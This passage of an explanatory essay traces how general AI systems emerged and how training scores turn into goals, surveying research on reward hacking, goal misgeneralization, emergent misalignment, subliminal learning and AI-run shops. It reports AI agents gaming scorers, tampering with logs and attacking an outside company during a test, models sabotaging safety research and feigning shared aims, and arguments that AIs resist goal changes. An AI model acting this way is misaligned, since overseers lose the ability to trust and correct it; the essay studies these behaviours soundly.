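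Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* notes that the company concedes this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A model can write ten lines of code for a task that an engineer would have done in two.

Writing code is also different from leading research, and in the same account engineers still direct and review the work. To measure AI-led research, laboratories would have to record who chose the question, who designed the experiment and who judged the result sound, and they could reasonably count each of these differently. The code figures are good evidence that programming has become central, but much weaker evidence that models could run a laboratory.

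### What the laboratories set out to build

OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a non-profit research company that would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its founders wanted a leading institution to be in place when human-level AI came within reach, and donors had committed $1 billion. They also gave a reason for not starting with a narrow product. Early researchers had expected solving tasks such as chess to reveal the methods behind human intelligence, but each solution was much less general than they had hoped.

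DeepMind had started five years earlier. Google DeepMind, which now combines it with Google Brain, describes DeepMind's original purpose as "building general AI systems". A laboratory's later account of its own beginnings is weak evidence, but Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, describes an August 2010 talk in which co-founder Demis Hassabis began to say what he wanted to build, stalled, and then said "AGI". His hesitation fits the forum poster's remark that people trying to build AGI seemed like kooks. After Google bought the company, Hassabis still gave its mission as "understanding and recreating intelligence itself" in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (2019), though he also mentioned work with other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent.

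Anthropic raised its first $124 million for research on "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" (Anthropic, 2021). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company expected to focus on research at first and would deploy such systems later. When Anthropic raised another $580 million, it still described its work mainly as research. When it announced its next funding round, it mentioned chat products and a service for software developers.

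Founders write such statements to attract donors, investors and staff, so the statements may exaggerate the original aims. But all three laboratories sought support before they had any product, whereas the warehouse program began as a product and was gradually widened.

### How much did business contribute?

The transformer is the strongest evidence for a commercial origin. Google, which earned most of its revenue from advertising and had a translation product, paid for the research. Scaruffi's guess that AGI might descend from an advertising algorithm looks wrong so far, but later laboratories did build on a design that advertising funded.

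Customers then influenced the training. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from people using OpenAI's models, and the final training stage, reinforcement learning, used only these prompts. Ouyang and colleagues sorted a set of these requests by type. Nearly 46% asked the model to generate text, about 12% asked open questions, 11% asked for ideas and 8% were chat.

The researchers also trained versions of GPT-3 on two collections of public research tasks. When raters compared each model with the same baseline, they preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time and the other two 27% and 30% of the time. This gave a company that wanted satisfied customers a clear reason to train on what customers asked for.

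Revenue probably also affects which skills companies train their models in today. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and reported that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. A company with customers like these has good reason to focus its next training run on programming, even if it would have done so anyway to speed up its own research.

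So business supplied an important early method and much of the later direction. In between, a laboratory that had set out to build general AI trained one model on an enormous range of text to see how general it would become.

### Narrow products now start from general models

In 2015, a company selling accounting software might have collected thousands of labelled invoices to train a program that was useful for little besides reading invoices. Such a company can now rent access to a general model, describe the job in words, and connect the model to a customer's ledgers. The ability to read an invoice comes from the model's developer, and the company adds the records, the permissions and the screens that staff use.

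Claude Code, a well-documented example from 2026, began with a general model and narrowed it to one kind of work. Programming tools are an old kind of business software, and they could instead have become general by adding features year after year. Because Claude Code's seller also developed the model, it is better evidence that specialized products come from general models than of how independent software firms behave. The Pentagon's ChatGPT Mil also came from a general model, and carmakers have begun to use such models too.

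Established software companies also use AI to write their own code. Salesforce has given a figure close to Microsoft's 30%, according to Fortune. A product that has been sold for decades may therefore contain a growing amount of code that a recent model wrote.

Customers still have some influence on the general model. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took prompts from a web page where customers tried out the models, used at most 200 from each user, and left out data from customers' live products. A firm could therefore affect the general model through its prompts, even though the model didn't develop from any of the firm's own software.

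### Which guesses were right?

The leading general systems came from laboratories that set out to build them, so the most accurate answer in *AI origin question* was the objector's, that such systems would be built deliberately. However, the objector expected universities or governments to do most of the work and gave little attention to private companies. Google's work on translation gives some support to the first poster, who doubted that people would gain the necessary knowledge without making money on the way.

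People now talk to general AI through assistants, as the poster guessed, but these systems did not develop from earlier assistants. Developers started with a text predictor that could already do many tasks, then made it behave like an assistant. The poster had imagined an improved Siri, and described Siri itself as an improved version of Clippy, the animated helper in Microsoft Office.

Tomasik's assistants could predict people's wishes before they could carry most of them out. Today's systems developed in the opposite order. GPT-3 had a wide range of abilities before the reward model predicted what people would like. The reward model predicted the preferences of hired raters rather than those of the owner, so today's systems only loosely fit Tomasik's picture of an assistant that copies one person.

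The commenter who called the artificial programmer "too narrow" underestimated it. Programming turned out to be easy to check, valuable to customers and useful for building the next model, much as Drexler's account would suggest. Forecasts in which AI automates engineering before other work also start from programming. But the artificial programmer was not the origin the forum poster had in mind, because today's programming systems learned to predict general text before they learned to complete software projects.

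GPT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 developed one approach in steps, and Brown and colleagues cite evidence that prediction error falls smoothly as models grow. This supports Tomasik's view that generality comes in degrees. But he expected the difficult part to be connecting many narrow modules into one agent, and he doubted that researchers could avoid this by "scaling up deep reinforcement learning or something". Scaling up text prediction produced much of the breadth of today's most general systems without a separate module for each ability.

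Tomasik's Center on Long-Term Risk essay contrasts Go, which has a limited number of legal moves, with the real world, which has almost unlimited possible actions. He notes that even a program that only prints strings of fewer than 50 letters has more possible outputs than there are atoms in the observable universe. A language model chooses from an even larger set of possible texts, but it does so one short piece at a time. The 2017 translator had a vocabulary of about 37,000 pieces for English and German, so at each step it chose among thousands of options rather than among all possible sentences.

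Tomasik's dates look too late. In one of his timelines, progress in AGI captures public attention around 2040, and in another, assistants do some mundane tasks unsupervised by 2035. Both had happened by 2026. In February 2015 he admitted that AI risk had become a mainstream topic "far sooner than I imagined it would". He also gave only about a 75% chance that people would build human-level AI within roughly 300 years, barring a major disaster. That now seems very cautious, though the question isn't settled yet.

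### Could another line of software still supply what is missing?

The older guesses could still turn out to be right. People disagree about whether any current system is an AGI. If none is, the first AGI may not come from language models, even though today's most general software did.

Tomasik collected several statements of this kind in 2017. The computer scientist Stuart Russell expected that "at least half a dozen major breakthroughs" would be needed. Another researcher, Bryce Wiedenbeck, thought that something like deep learning might remain as a component for solving specific problems, while other kinds of learning systems did the rest. Progress since then has weakened the case that methods like deep learning would stall early, but they may still be missing something.

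The transformer replaced an established design. Researchers had spent years improving recurrent networks when Vaswani and colleagues introduced a model that didn't use recurrence. Another design could replace the transformer in the same way, and it could come from robotics, driving or trading. If a system built on that design learned mainly from road traffic or share prices, it would again be unclear what the system had inherited from that work.

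Developers seem more likely to add a missing method to the general models they already have than to build a general system from the specialized software where the method originated. Learning from human preferences, for example, began with Atari games and simulated robots. Developers later applied the method to language models without carrying over the game-playing or robot-control systems. A breakthrough in driving software could spread in the same way, since developers would have a strong reason to combine it with models that already contain so much knowledge. The resulting AGI would use a method from driving software, but driving might shape it no more than Atari games shaped ChatGPT.

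## How does the way an AI is trained become what it aims at, and does that last?

Working out which parts of a system's history affect its goals requires some account of how training produces goals.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. On this view, a very intelligent system could care only about making paperclips.

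The thesis is a good reply to anyone who expects a clever enough machine to work out the right values by itself. But it only concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it doesn't help predict what a particular machine will aim at. Similarly, a baby can in principle learn any human language, but a child who grows up in Lisbon will almost certainly speak Portuguese.

Bostrom thought people could predict an AI's goals if competent designers had succeeded in giving it particular ones, or if it was a copy of a human brain and had inherited human motives. Today's language models partly fit each case. Developers choose the training objective but don't write the goals themselves, and the models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing but aren't copies of anyone's brain.

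### How a score changes a network

One of the simplest rules for adjusting a network's weights in reinforcement learning is

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here s is the situation, a is the action the network took, and π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to that action. θ is all the weights, and Δθ is the change in them. The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. R is the score, and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A positive score makes the action more likely next time, and a negative score makes it less likely. In a version now common for language models, the model attempts the same task several times, and R for each attempt depends on how far its score is above or below the average.

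In this formula, the score only scales the change. Training strengthens whatever calculation inside the network led to the action. That calculation might have involved a prediction of the score, a representation of what the user needed, or a habit that happened to work. If all of these would have produced the same action, the score can't distinguish between them. Which one the network learns then depends on what it had already learned and which pattern is easiest to pick up.

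In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik recounts that Bill Hibbard proposed an AI with the goal of increasing happy human faces, and Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Tomasik answers that nobody would train an AI on smiles alone. Given smiles and lots of other signals, he argues, an AI would develop a compact model of why people smile and aim at what that model describes. He may be right, but only if the training includes enough cases where people smile without being happy or are happy without smiling, because otherwise counting smiles scores just as well and is simpler to learn.

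### A firm scored on recorded profit

Researchers have let language models run small shops. Suppose a program similarly runs a mail-order furniture firm, and training scores it on the profit recorded in the accounts. In 980 of its 1,000 decisions, the action that is best for the customer, such as answering a question quickly or replacing a cracked table before it ships, also adds the most to recorded profit. Each of these actions adds £10. In the other 20 decisions, the firm has overcharged a customer by £40 and the customer hasn't noticed. Returning the money would be best for the customer, but keeping quiet would leave £40 more in the accounts.

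| Aim | 980 ordinary decisions | 20 overcharges | Recorded profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve customers | £9,800 | −£800 | £9,000 |
| Raise the recorded figure | £9,800 | £0 | £9,800 |

The two aims lead to the same choice in 98% of decisions. A manager who checked 20 decisions at random would have about a two-thirds chance (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67) of seeing none in which they differ. The two programs do get different training scores, but the one that keeps the money scores higher. If training had included no overcharges, both programs would have scored the same, and nothing in the record would have shown which aim the program had.

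Now suppose the firm lets the program correct entries in the ledger. A program that aims to serve customers has little use for this. One that aims to raise the recorded figure can enter sales that never happened, which is easier than selling furniture. Its goal hasn't changed, but that goal used to lead to different choices from serving customers in 2% of decisions, and now it conflicts with the firm's basic purpose.

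Something like this happens in experiments. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a small language model on tasks it could complete within the stated rules, but where breaking a rule earned more reward. In one task, the model had a limit on requests to an outside service, and exceeding the limit let it do more real work. In another, it had to repair software and publish evidence that the repair worked. Training pushed the reported score close to its maximum while actual repair fell. The instructions stated the rules throughout, so ignorance of them doesn't explain the result.

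Even when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded a violation, 128 rounds of updates were enough for the model to commit profitable violations in 97.9% of attempts on one version of the outside-service task.

Shen also tried subtracting a fixed penalty from the score whenever the record of an attempt contained a violation. In theory, following the rules becomes the best strategy exactly when the penalty is larger than the extra score a violation can earn. On 32 unfamiliar tasks with changing requirements, the model completed 89.1% without a violation with this training and 53.1% without it. It did all the real work in both cases.

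For the furniture firm, a £50 penalty would outweigh the £40 gain from an overcharge only if an auditor caught more than 80% of overcharges. Shen had built the tasks so that a program could check every step. Most employers can't do that, and the decisions hardest for them to check are probably those where the recorded figure and the customer's interests differ most.

### A game with the coin in the wrong place

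A system learned the wrong aim in a 2022 experiment, even though its training rewarded the right one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained a network on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the character still dodged the obstacles skilfully but often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

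"Get the coin" and "go right" had earned identical scores in training, as the furniture firm's two aims would have without any overcharges. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else in a small share of the training levels, the failure became much less common. So a few informative cases can change what a system learns. The CoinRun system learned the intended aim from them because its score still depended on the coin, but the furniture firm's program would learn from the overcharges to keep the money.

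The CoinRun network started with random weights and learned only from the game. A language model has already learned a lot about people before reinforcement learning begins, including how dishonest people tend to behave, and this seems to affect what it learns from a bad example.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for the flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. When the researchers then asked the model about subjects the fine-tuning hadn't covered, it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on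 a set of questions chosen to bring out this behavior, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled programming tasks.

The researchers also trained another copy of the model on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a class on security. That copy answered the test questions normally. Since both copies had learned to produce the same code, the first copy's harmful answers must have come from what its examples implied about whoever was writing the code.

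Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones. They also produced it with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers. A reward score carries far less information than a written example, so the model can't have copied its broader bad behaviour from the training signal. Wang and colleagues suggest that this behaviour was already represented in the model and easy to bring out.

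It is less clear how often this would happen in ordinary training. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six small models on examples that were half ordinary chat and half bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. Only one became significantly misaligned, giving bad answers 18% of the time. This looks reassuring, since developers nearly always mix their training data.

Dubiński and colleagues, however, found that a model can answer ordinary questions normally and still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembles its harmful training data. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of ordinary chat and insecure code. Even with 90% insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when asked to format its answers as Python code, a model trained with just 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. In another experiment, a fifth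 of the training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

A system could therefore keep an aim from its original use and show it only when a task resembles that use. If an AI was first trained for debt collection, a conversation about unpaid rent might bring out behaviour that no general test had found. Further training weakens the effect. After 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful chat, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers under the programming format fell to 0.41%, though a model that had not been fine-tuned gave none.

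### When a model learns to cheat on its tests

The insecure code and the bad advice came from people who had set out to make a model worse. Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* studied a problem that developers run into by accident. MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model ways to pass programming tests without solving the problems, then trained it in coding environments that the company had used for its own models. The model learned to cheat, and also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share its developers' aims.

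Dubiński and colleagues report that when Anthropic tried to correct this with ordinary safety training, based on human ratings of chat, the misalignment disappeared from tests that looked like chat. But up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted on its own with tools. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. The model still cheated, but the spread to other bad behaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Researchers call this inoculation prompting, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude.

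The remedy makes sense if the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat also tend to lie and do harm. Once the model is told that cheating is allowed, cheating no longer implies bad character, much as writing insecure code doesn't when the code is for a security class.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated the main results with Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. They used 103 programming problems and altered the tests so that a correct solution would fail. The model could pass by stopping the program before the tests ran or by writing in the expected answers. It learned to cheat in these ways almost every time, and misaligned behaviour rose as cheating did. With an inoculation prompt, the model still cheated but was about as well behaved elsewhere as models that had never learned to cheat. Repairing the tests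 also worked, and is the more obvious solution when a developer knows where the flaws are.

The results differ between laboratories. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from inoculation. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, but not broadly malicious. In fine-tuning experiments, Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models could become misaligned again when a later prompt resembled the inoculation, and in one case even when it gave the opposite instruction. This happened less when the training examples were the model's own answers or included its reasoning, both of which are true of Anthropic's method. It seems well established that cheating can spread to other behaviour, but how far it spreads depends on the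 model, the training and the test.

### Agents that studied their own scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and were supposed to work in isolation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to examine what the agents had done. Their report is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

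According to a summary by the contractor, Greenblatt (2026), the agents found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours. They then spent days working together to make the scorer accept their cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 of them took part in the attack, and the investigators concluded that the motive was to understand how the scorer worked.

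The agents' behaviour looks a lot like that of the furniture program with access to the ledger. If training rewards passing a check, the check is worth studying, and a capable enough system may put more effort into that than into the task. The behaviour also suggests that the way an AI is tested can give it an aim unrelated to the trade it is tested on, so an AI could learn the same aim from scored hacking tasks as from scored accounting tasks.

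But the motive is inferred from what the agents wrote, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. The agents may also have tried to understand the scorer in order to finish an assigned task, rather than because they valued understanding it for itself. Investigators would learn more by tracing the behaviour to its source. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that future investigators check whether particular reinforcement learning runs had strengthened the misbehaviour. Without that evidence, the incident fits the account of how scores become goals but can't confirm it.

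### Characters learned from human writing

So far, this section has explained a system's goals mainly by the score. Another view is that the goals come mostly from material learned in pretraining, and the score only selects from it. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters because it has to predict text by and about many different people. Later training selects one of these characters, the helpful assistant, and refines it. Anthropic's shorter account for general readers, *Persona selection model*, describes human-like behaviour as the default, which developers don't have to work to produce.

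This explains the insecure-code experiments rather well. Someone who provides unsafe code without warning the user is probably careless or malicious, so training a model on such code makes it more likely to act like a careless or malicious character in general. A teacher who writes the same code for a security class is neither careless nor malicious, so training on that example should not have this effect.

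Wang and colleagues found direct evidence inside the network using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into components that often correspond to recognisable ideas. Out of 2.1 million components, they identified ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. In ordinary text, the strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and several others related to sarcasm. Turning up the strongest one made normal GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down in the misaligned versions suppressed the misalignment. Some reasoning models that had learned to give wrong answers referred to themselves in their reasoning as a different character, such as a "bad boy".

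Some weaker evidence also suggests that the outcome depends on the model's state before the narrow training begins. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on different questions before fine-tuning to partly predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterward. They describe the overall correlation only as a potential signal.

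If the character view is right, training a language model to make money would select among the businesspeople in its training text rather than create a profit-seeker from nothing. Those businesspeople include both honest shopkeepers and swindlers, and the details of the score would influence which kind was selected. The furniture firm's 20 overcharges would favour the swindler.

*The persona selection model* acknowledges an important gap in this view: a model might have sources of agency outside the assistant character. The Hugging Face incident can be read either way. People cheat in exams, share answers and try to find out how the examiner marks, so a character drawn from human writing could have behaved as the agents did. Alternatively, long reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks may have given the agents an interest in scorers that has little to do with any human character.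 The character view will probably become less useful as developers spend more of their training on such tasks, though nobody has measured how much less.

### Do the first goals last?

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave a general reason to expect an AI to protect its goals. An agent compares its options by its present goals. It can predict that if it let somebody change those goals, its future self would work toward something else, which is usually a worse outcome by its present goals. It will therefore try to prevent the change. A furniture program that aims to raise the recorded figure would have a reason to avoid an update that made it care about honest accounts, because honest accounts would lower the figure.

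The argument works for almost any goal, so it doesn't depend on the AI having a survival instinct or disliking change. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that would have to use too much of its resources to store its goal. A larger limitation is that the argument applies only to an agent that has a settled goal, understands that training could change it, and has some way to interfere. The CoinRun network had no understanding that it was being trained. Today's language models can describe their training quite well, but it isn't clear that their goals are settled enough for the argument to apply.

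Humans don't reliably protect their goals from change. Tomasik notes in his Reducing Suffering essay that someone indoctrinated in an ideology from childhood may eventually reject it. He expects some risk of the same drift in complex systems that keep learning and modifying themselves. The warehouse program with fifteen years of additions would be such a system, and it could drift from good aims as easily as from bad ones.

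In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik proposes giving AIs their values while they are still weak. He compares simple AIs to toddlers, whom parents can safely teach right from wrong because toddlers don't have superpowers. Developers could reward and punish an AI's actions, show it large collections of moral judgements, or have it infer the goals behind people's good behaviour. They could then improve its values along with its intelligence. He thought that if developers waited until an AI had reached human level, it might resist or pretend to cooperate. Jose and Stastny cite recent work on models that guard their goals or hide their abilities when developers try to modify them.

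To keep the values in place afterwards, Tomasik imagined designers lowering an AI's learning rate as it "grows up". In the formula above, this means reducing α, so that each new experience changes the weights less. For risky work, such as reading an enemy's propaganda, the AI would switch to a "read-only" mode in which α is zero. Most language models already work this way when people use them. Conversations don't change the weights, so the model's goals can drift only when the developer trains it again.

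The experiments give mixed support to the idea that the effects of early training last. In one case, at least, the effects of narrow, recent training were easy to undo. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on secure code after training on insecure code had made it misaligned. A little over a hundred examples reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on good health advice, which had nothing to do with code, worked nearly as well.

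Associations from pretraining were much harder to change. Jose and Stastny tested whether they could inoculate a model in advance, without adding anything to its later prompts. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a respectable way to help developers find flaws. The model seemed to accept this view, as it spoke well of reward hacking and defended the view in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that never saw the documents. Its training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of bad behaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

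The same technique did work when there was no existing belief to overcome. Models trained on documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical stances adopted those stances once they had learned to cheat. The most likely explanation is that the link between cheating and malice appears across so much human writing that 56,000 documents can't remove it. If so, the lessons that last are the ones taught most widely in training, regardless of when they were taught. Human writing would then have a more lasting effect on a system that began as a language model than the first product someone made from it. Business training would have to be very long or very consistent to have a similar effect.

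### From one model to the next

Goals could also pass from one model to another, which matters because a line of software lasts longer than any one model. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found an unexpected way for this to happen. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a "student" model on the lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it answered "owl" about 60% of the time, up from about 12%. Misalignment could also pass through lists of numbers.

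The effect generally appeared only when the teacher and the student came from the same base model, and so started from the same weights. This limits its importance for long lines of software. Cloud and colleagues also argued mathematically that if two networks start from the same weights, a small enough step toward imitating any of the teacher's outputs also moves the student toward the teacher in general. The numbers contain no message about owls that a different network could decode.

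Developers often train a new generation of models from scratch, starting with random weights and repeating pretraining. GPT-3, for example, inherited mainly a method from GPT-2. A hidden preference in the old weights would then have no obvious way to pass into the new ones, even if the older model had written some of the new model's training data. An AI that wanted to protect its goals in Omohundro's sense would have to influence its successor's training. That is harder than resisting a change to itself, though less so if the AI writes most of the developer's code.

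Ordinary distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can still pass on traits that those outputs openly express, even when the models are unrelated. An older model that grades a newer one during training can also pass on its preferences through the scores it gives.

Developers can also reuse the training tasks. Suppose the furniture firm replaces its program every two years with one built on a new model, but keeps scoring each one on recorded profit. Each program inherits nothing from the one before, but still learns to keep quiet about overcharges.

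## What would an AI developed to run businesses want and understand?

In Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003), software takes over management before it takes over manual work. The story begins in a hamburger restaurant in Cary, North Carolina, where the chain installs an ordinary PC running a program called Manna. The program uses data from the cash registers and the time clock to predict when the bins will fill up and the toilets will need cleaning. Customers can press buttons around the restaurant to report a problem.

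Manna keeps a list of hundreds of tasks and gives them to employees through headsets, one step at a time. To clean the restroom, a worker named Jane puts a warning cone outside and says "OK", props the door open and says "OK", then fetches the mop. The program tracks her position through her headset and may send another employee to check her work.

Worker performance nearly doubles. The chain cuts more than 3,000 managers and assistant managers, which saves almost $100 million a year, and saves another $150 million through better staffing and higher productivity. The total is roughly $250,000 for each of its approximately 1,000 restaurants. A rival that kept its human managers would have to charge more or earn less, so the other chains install similar software. Soon nearly every American business with many minimum-wage workers has done the same.

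Brain made these figures up, so they aren't evidence that such software would work so well. He uses the story to argue that management could be automated before manual work. Much of a manager's work consists of taking in information and giving instructions, which a computer can do cheaply, while mopping a floor takes hands. Brain meant the argument seriously. His blog post *Straight out of Manna* (2006) pairs a passage from the story with news of Chris Snijders, a Dutch sociology professor. Snijders believed that computer models made routine management decisions better than managers did, and he had challenged companies to test their staff against his models. In the version quoted there, the software spreads across American business by about 2014.

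### Does running a firm require general intelligence?

Manna runs a restaurant without being very intelligent. The employees supply the eyesight, the hands and the common sense, and the program only has to divide the work into small enough steps. Real scheduling software can get by with even less. A basic shift planner solves a problem like this one:

minimise Σ wᵢ hⱼ xᵢⱼ, with Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≥ dⱼ for every shift j

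Here wᵢ is the hourly wage of employee i, hⱼ is the length of shift j, and dⱼ is the number of people the shift needs. The variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if employee i works shift j and 0 otherwise. The program searches for the cheapest rota that covers every shift. Running it longer won't reveal why someone keeps asking for Thursdays off, because the problem doesn't represent employees' reasons. A vendor can add a model that learns to forecast dⱼ from past sales, but its training rewards only what helps predict sales. This suggests that software could take over a good deal of management and remain narrow.

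The case for generality starts with the remaining work. Whoever runs a whole firm has to spend money months before earning it back, stay within the law, bargain with people who may be lying, and predict how staff and customers will react to a change. These problems overlap, so a decision to change suppliers might involve a contract, a cash shortage and a warehouse foreman who is about to resign. This work meets the criterion from the trading debate because doing it better keeps requiring knowledge of more fields.

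Both arguments can be right about different jobs. A firm could automate its rotas with the first kind of program and still need something close to AGI to replace its chief executive. The path claim depends on whether the first kind of program tends to grow into the second. Experiments with very small shops give some idea of how large the gap between them is.

### An AI shopkeeper in an office

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. According to Anthropic, the model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves. Brain's restaurant divides the work in much the same way. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions given to the model, which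 Anthropic nicknamed Claudius. It was instructed to "generate profits" and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru that sell for $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without finding out what they cost. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where staff could get it free. For a while, it asked customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

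It also failed to learn from corrections. An employee questioned offering a staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

At the end of March, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. It claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address, and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know what triggered this. The model may have taken on a character it had learned from human writing, where nearly all shopkeepers are people, but nobody has tested this.

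Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers on their own websites, and collect payment before placing an order. The business opened branches in New York and London, and mostly stopped having weeks with a loss.

One of the most effective changes was a procedure that required Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Customers got higher prices and longer waits, but both were realistic. Anthropic concluded that "bureaucracy matters", since checklists keep employees from repeating common mistakes. This supports Brain's side of the argument, because a fixed routine made up for some of the judgement the model lacked.

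Adding a manager helped less. Anthropic gave Claudius an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set targets such as selling 100 items in a week. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up revenue entirely. On some nights the two agents talked until morning about "eternal transcendence". They ran on the same model, so Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots.

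The remaining failures support the case for generality. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until someone told them that a 1958 American law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such deals. No designer of shop software would have thought to include a rule about this. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. After a vote on a name for the AI chief executive, Claudius announced that a man named Mihir had won the job itself.

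After Anthropic's staff grew tired of tricking Claudius, reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* took over. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the newspaper's shop started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

Andon Labs has continued to run real businesses this way. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with AI agents making all the business decisions. The company has since tried agents in larger shops. According to the news aggregator Distill Intelligence, one agent, Mona, made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and accepted a loss on an event for publicity. A human shop owner might do roughly the same, but a single sales total without costs is little evidence of how well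 Mona runs the business.

Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's problems came from its training as a helpful assistant, which led it to make decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice" rather than by market principles. Nobody had trained a model specifically to be a shopkeeper. If Anthropic is right, this is a small piece of evidence for the inheritance claim, because a habit from one job carried over into another despite direct instructions to make a profit. But the habit came from training as an assistant, so the case shows how a chatbot behaves as a shopkeeper, and that behavior is nearly the opposite of what people feared from business software.

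### A simulated year with a vending machine

Researchers can use a simulation to test many models on the same business. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes the first version of Andon Labs' test, in which a model orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee for a vending machine. Each task is simple, but a run takes more than 20 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs. Every model also had runs that went wrong, often because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. Some of these runs ended in long "meltdowns" from which the models rarely recovered.

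The breakdowns seem to have come from the difficulty of managing sensibly for months on end, which a shift planner never has to do because each rota is a fresh problem. Running out of memory was probably not the cause, because the breakdowns showed no clear link with when a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, became full.

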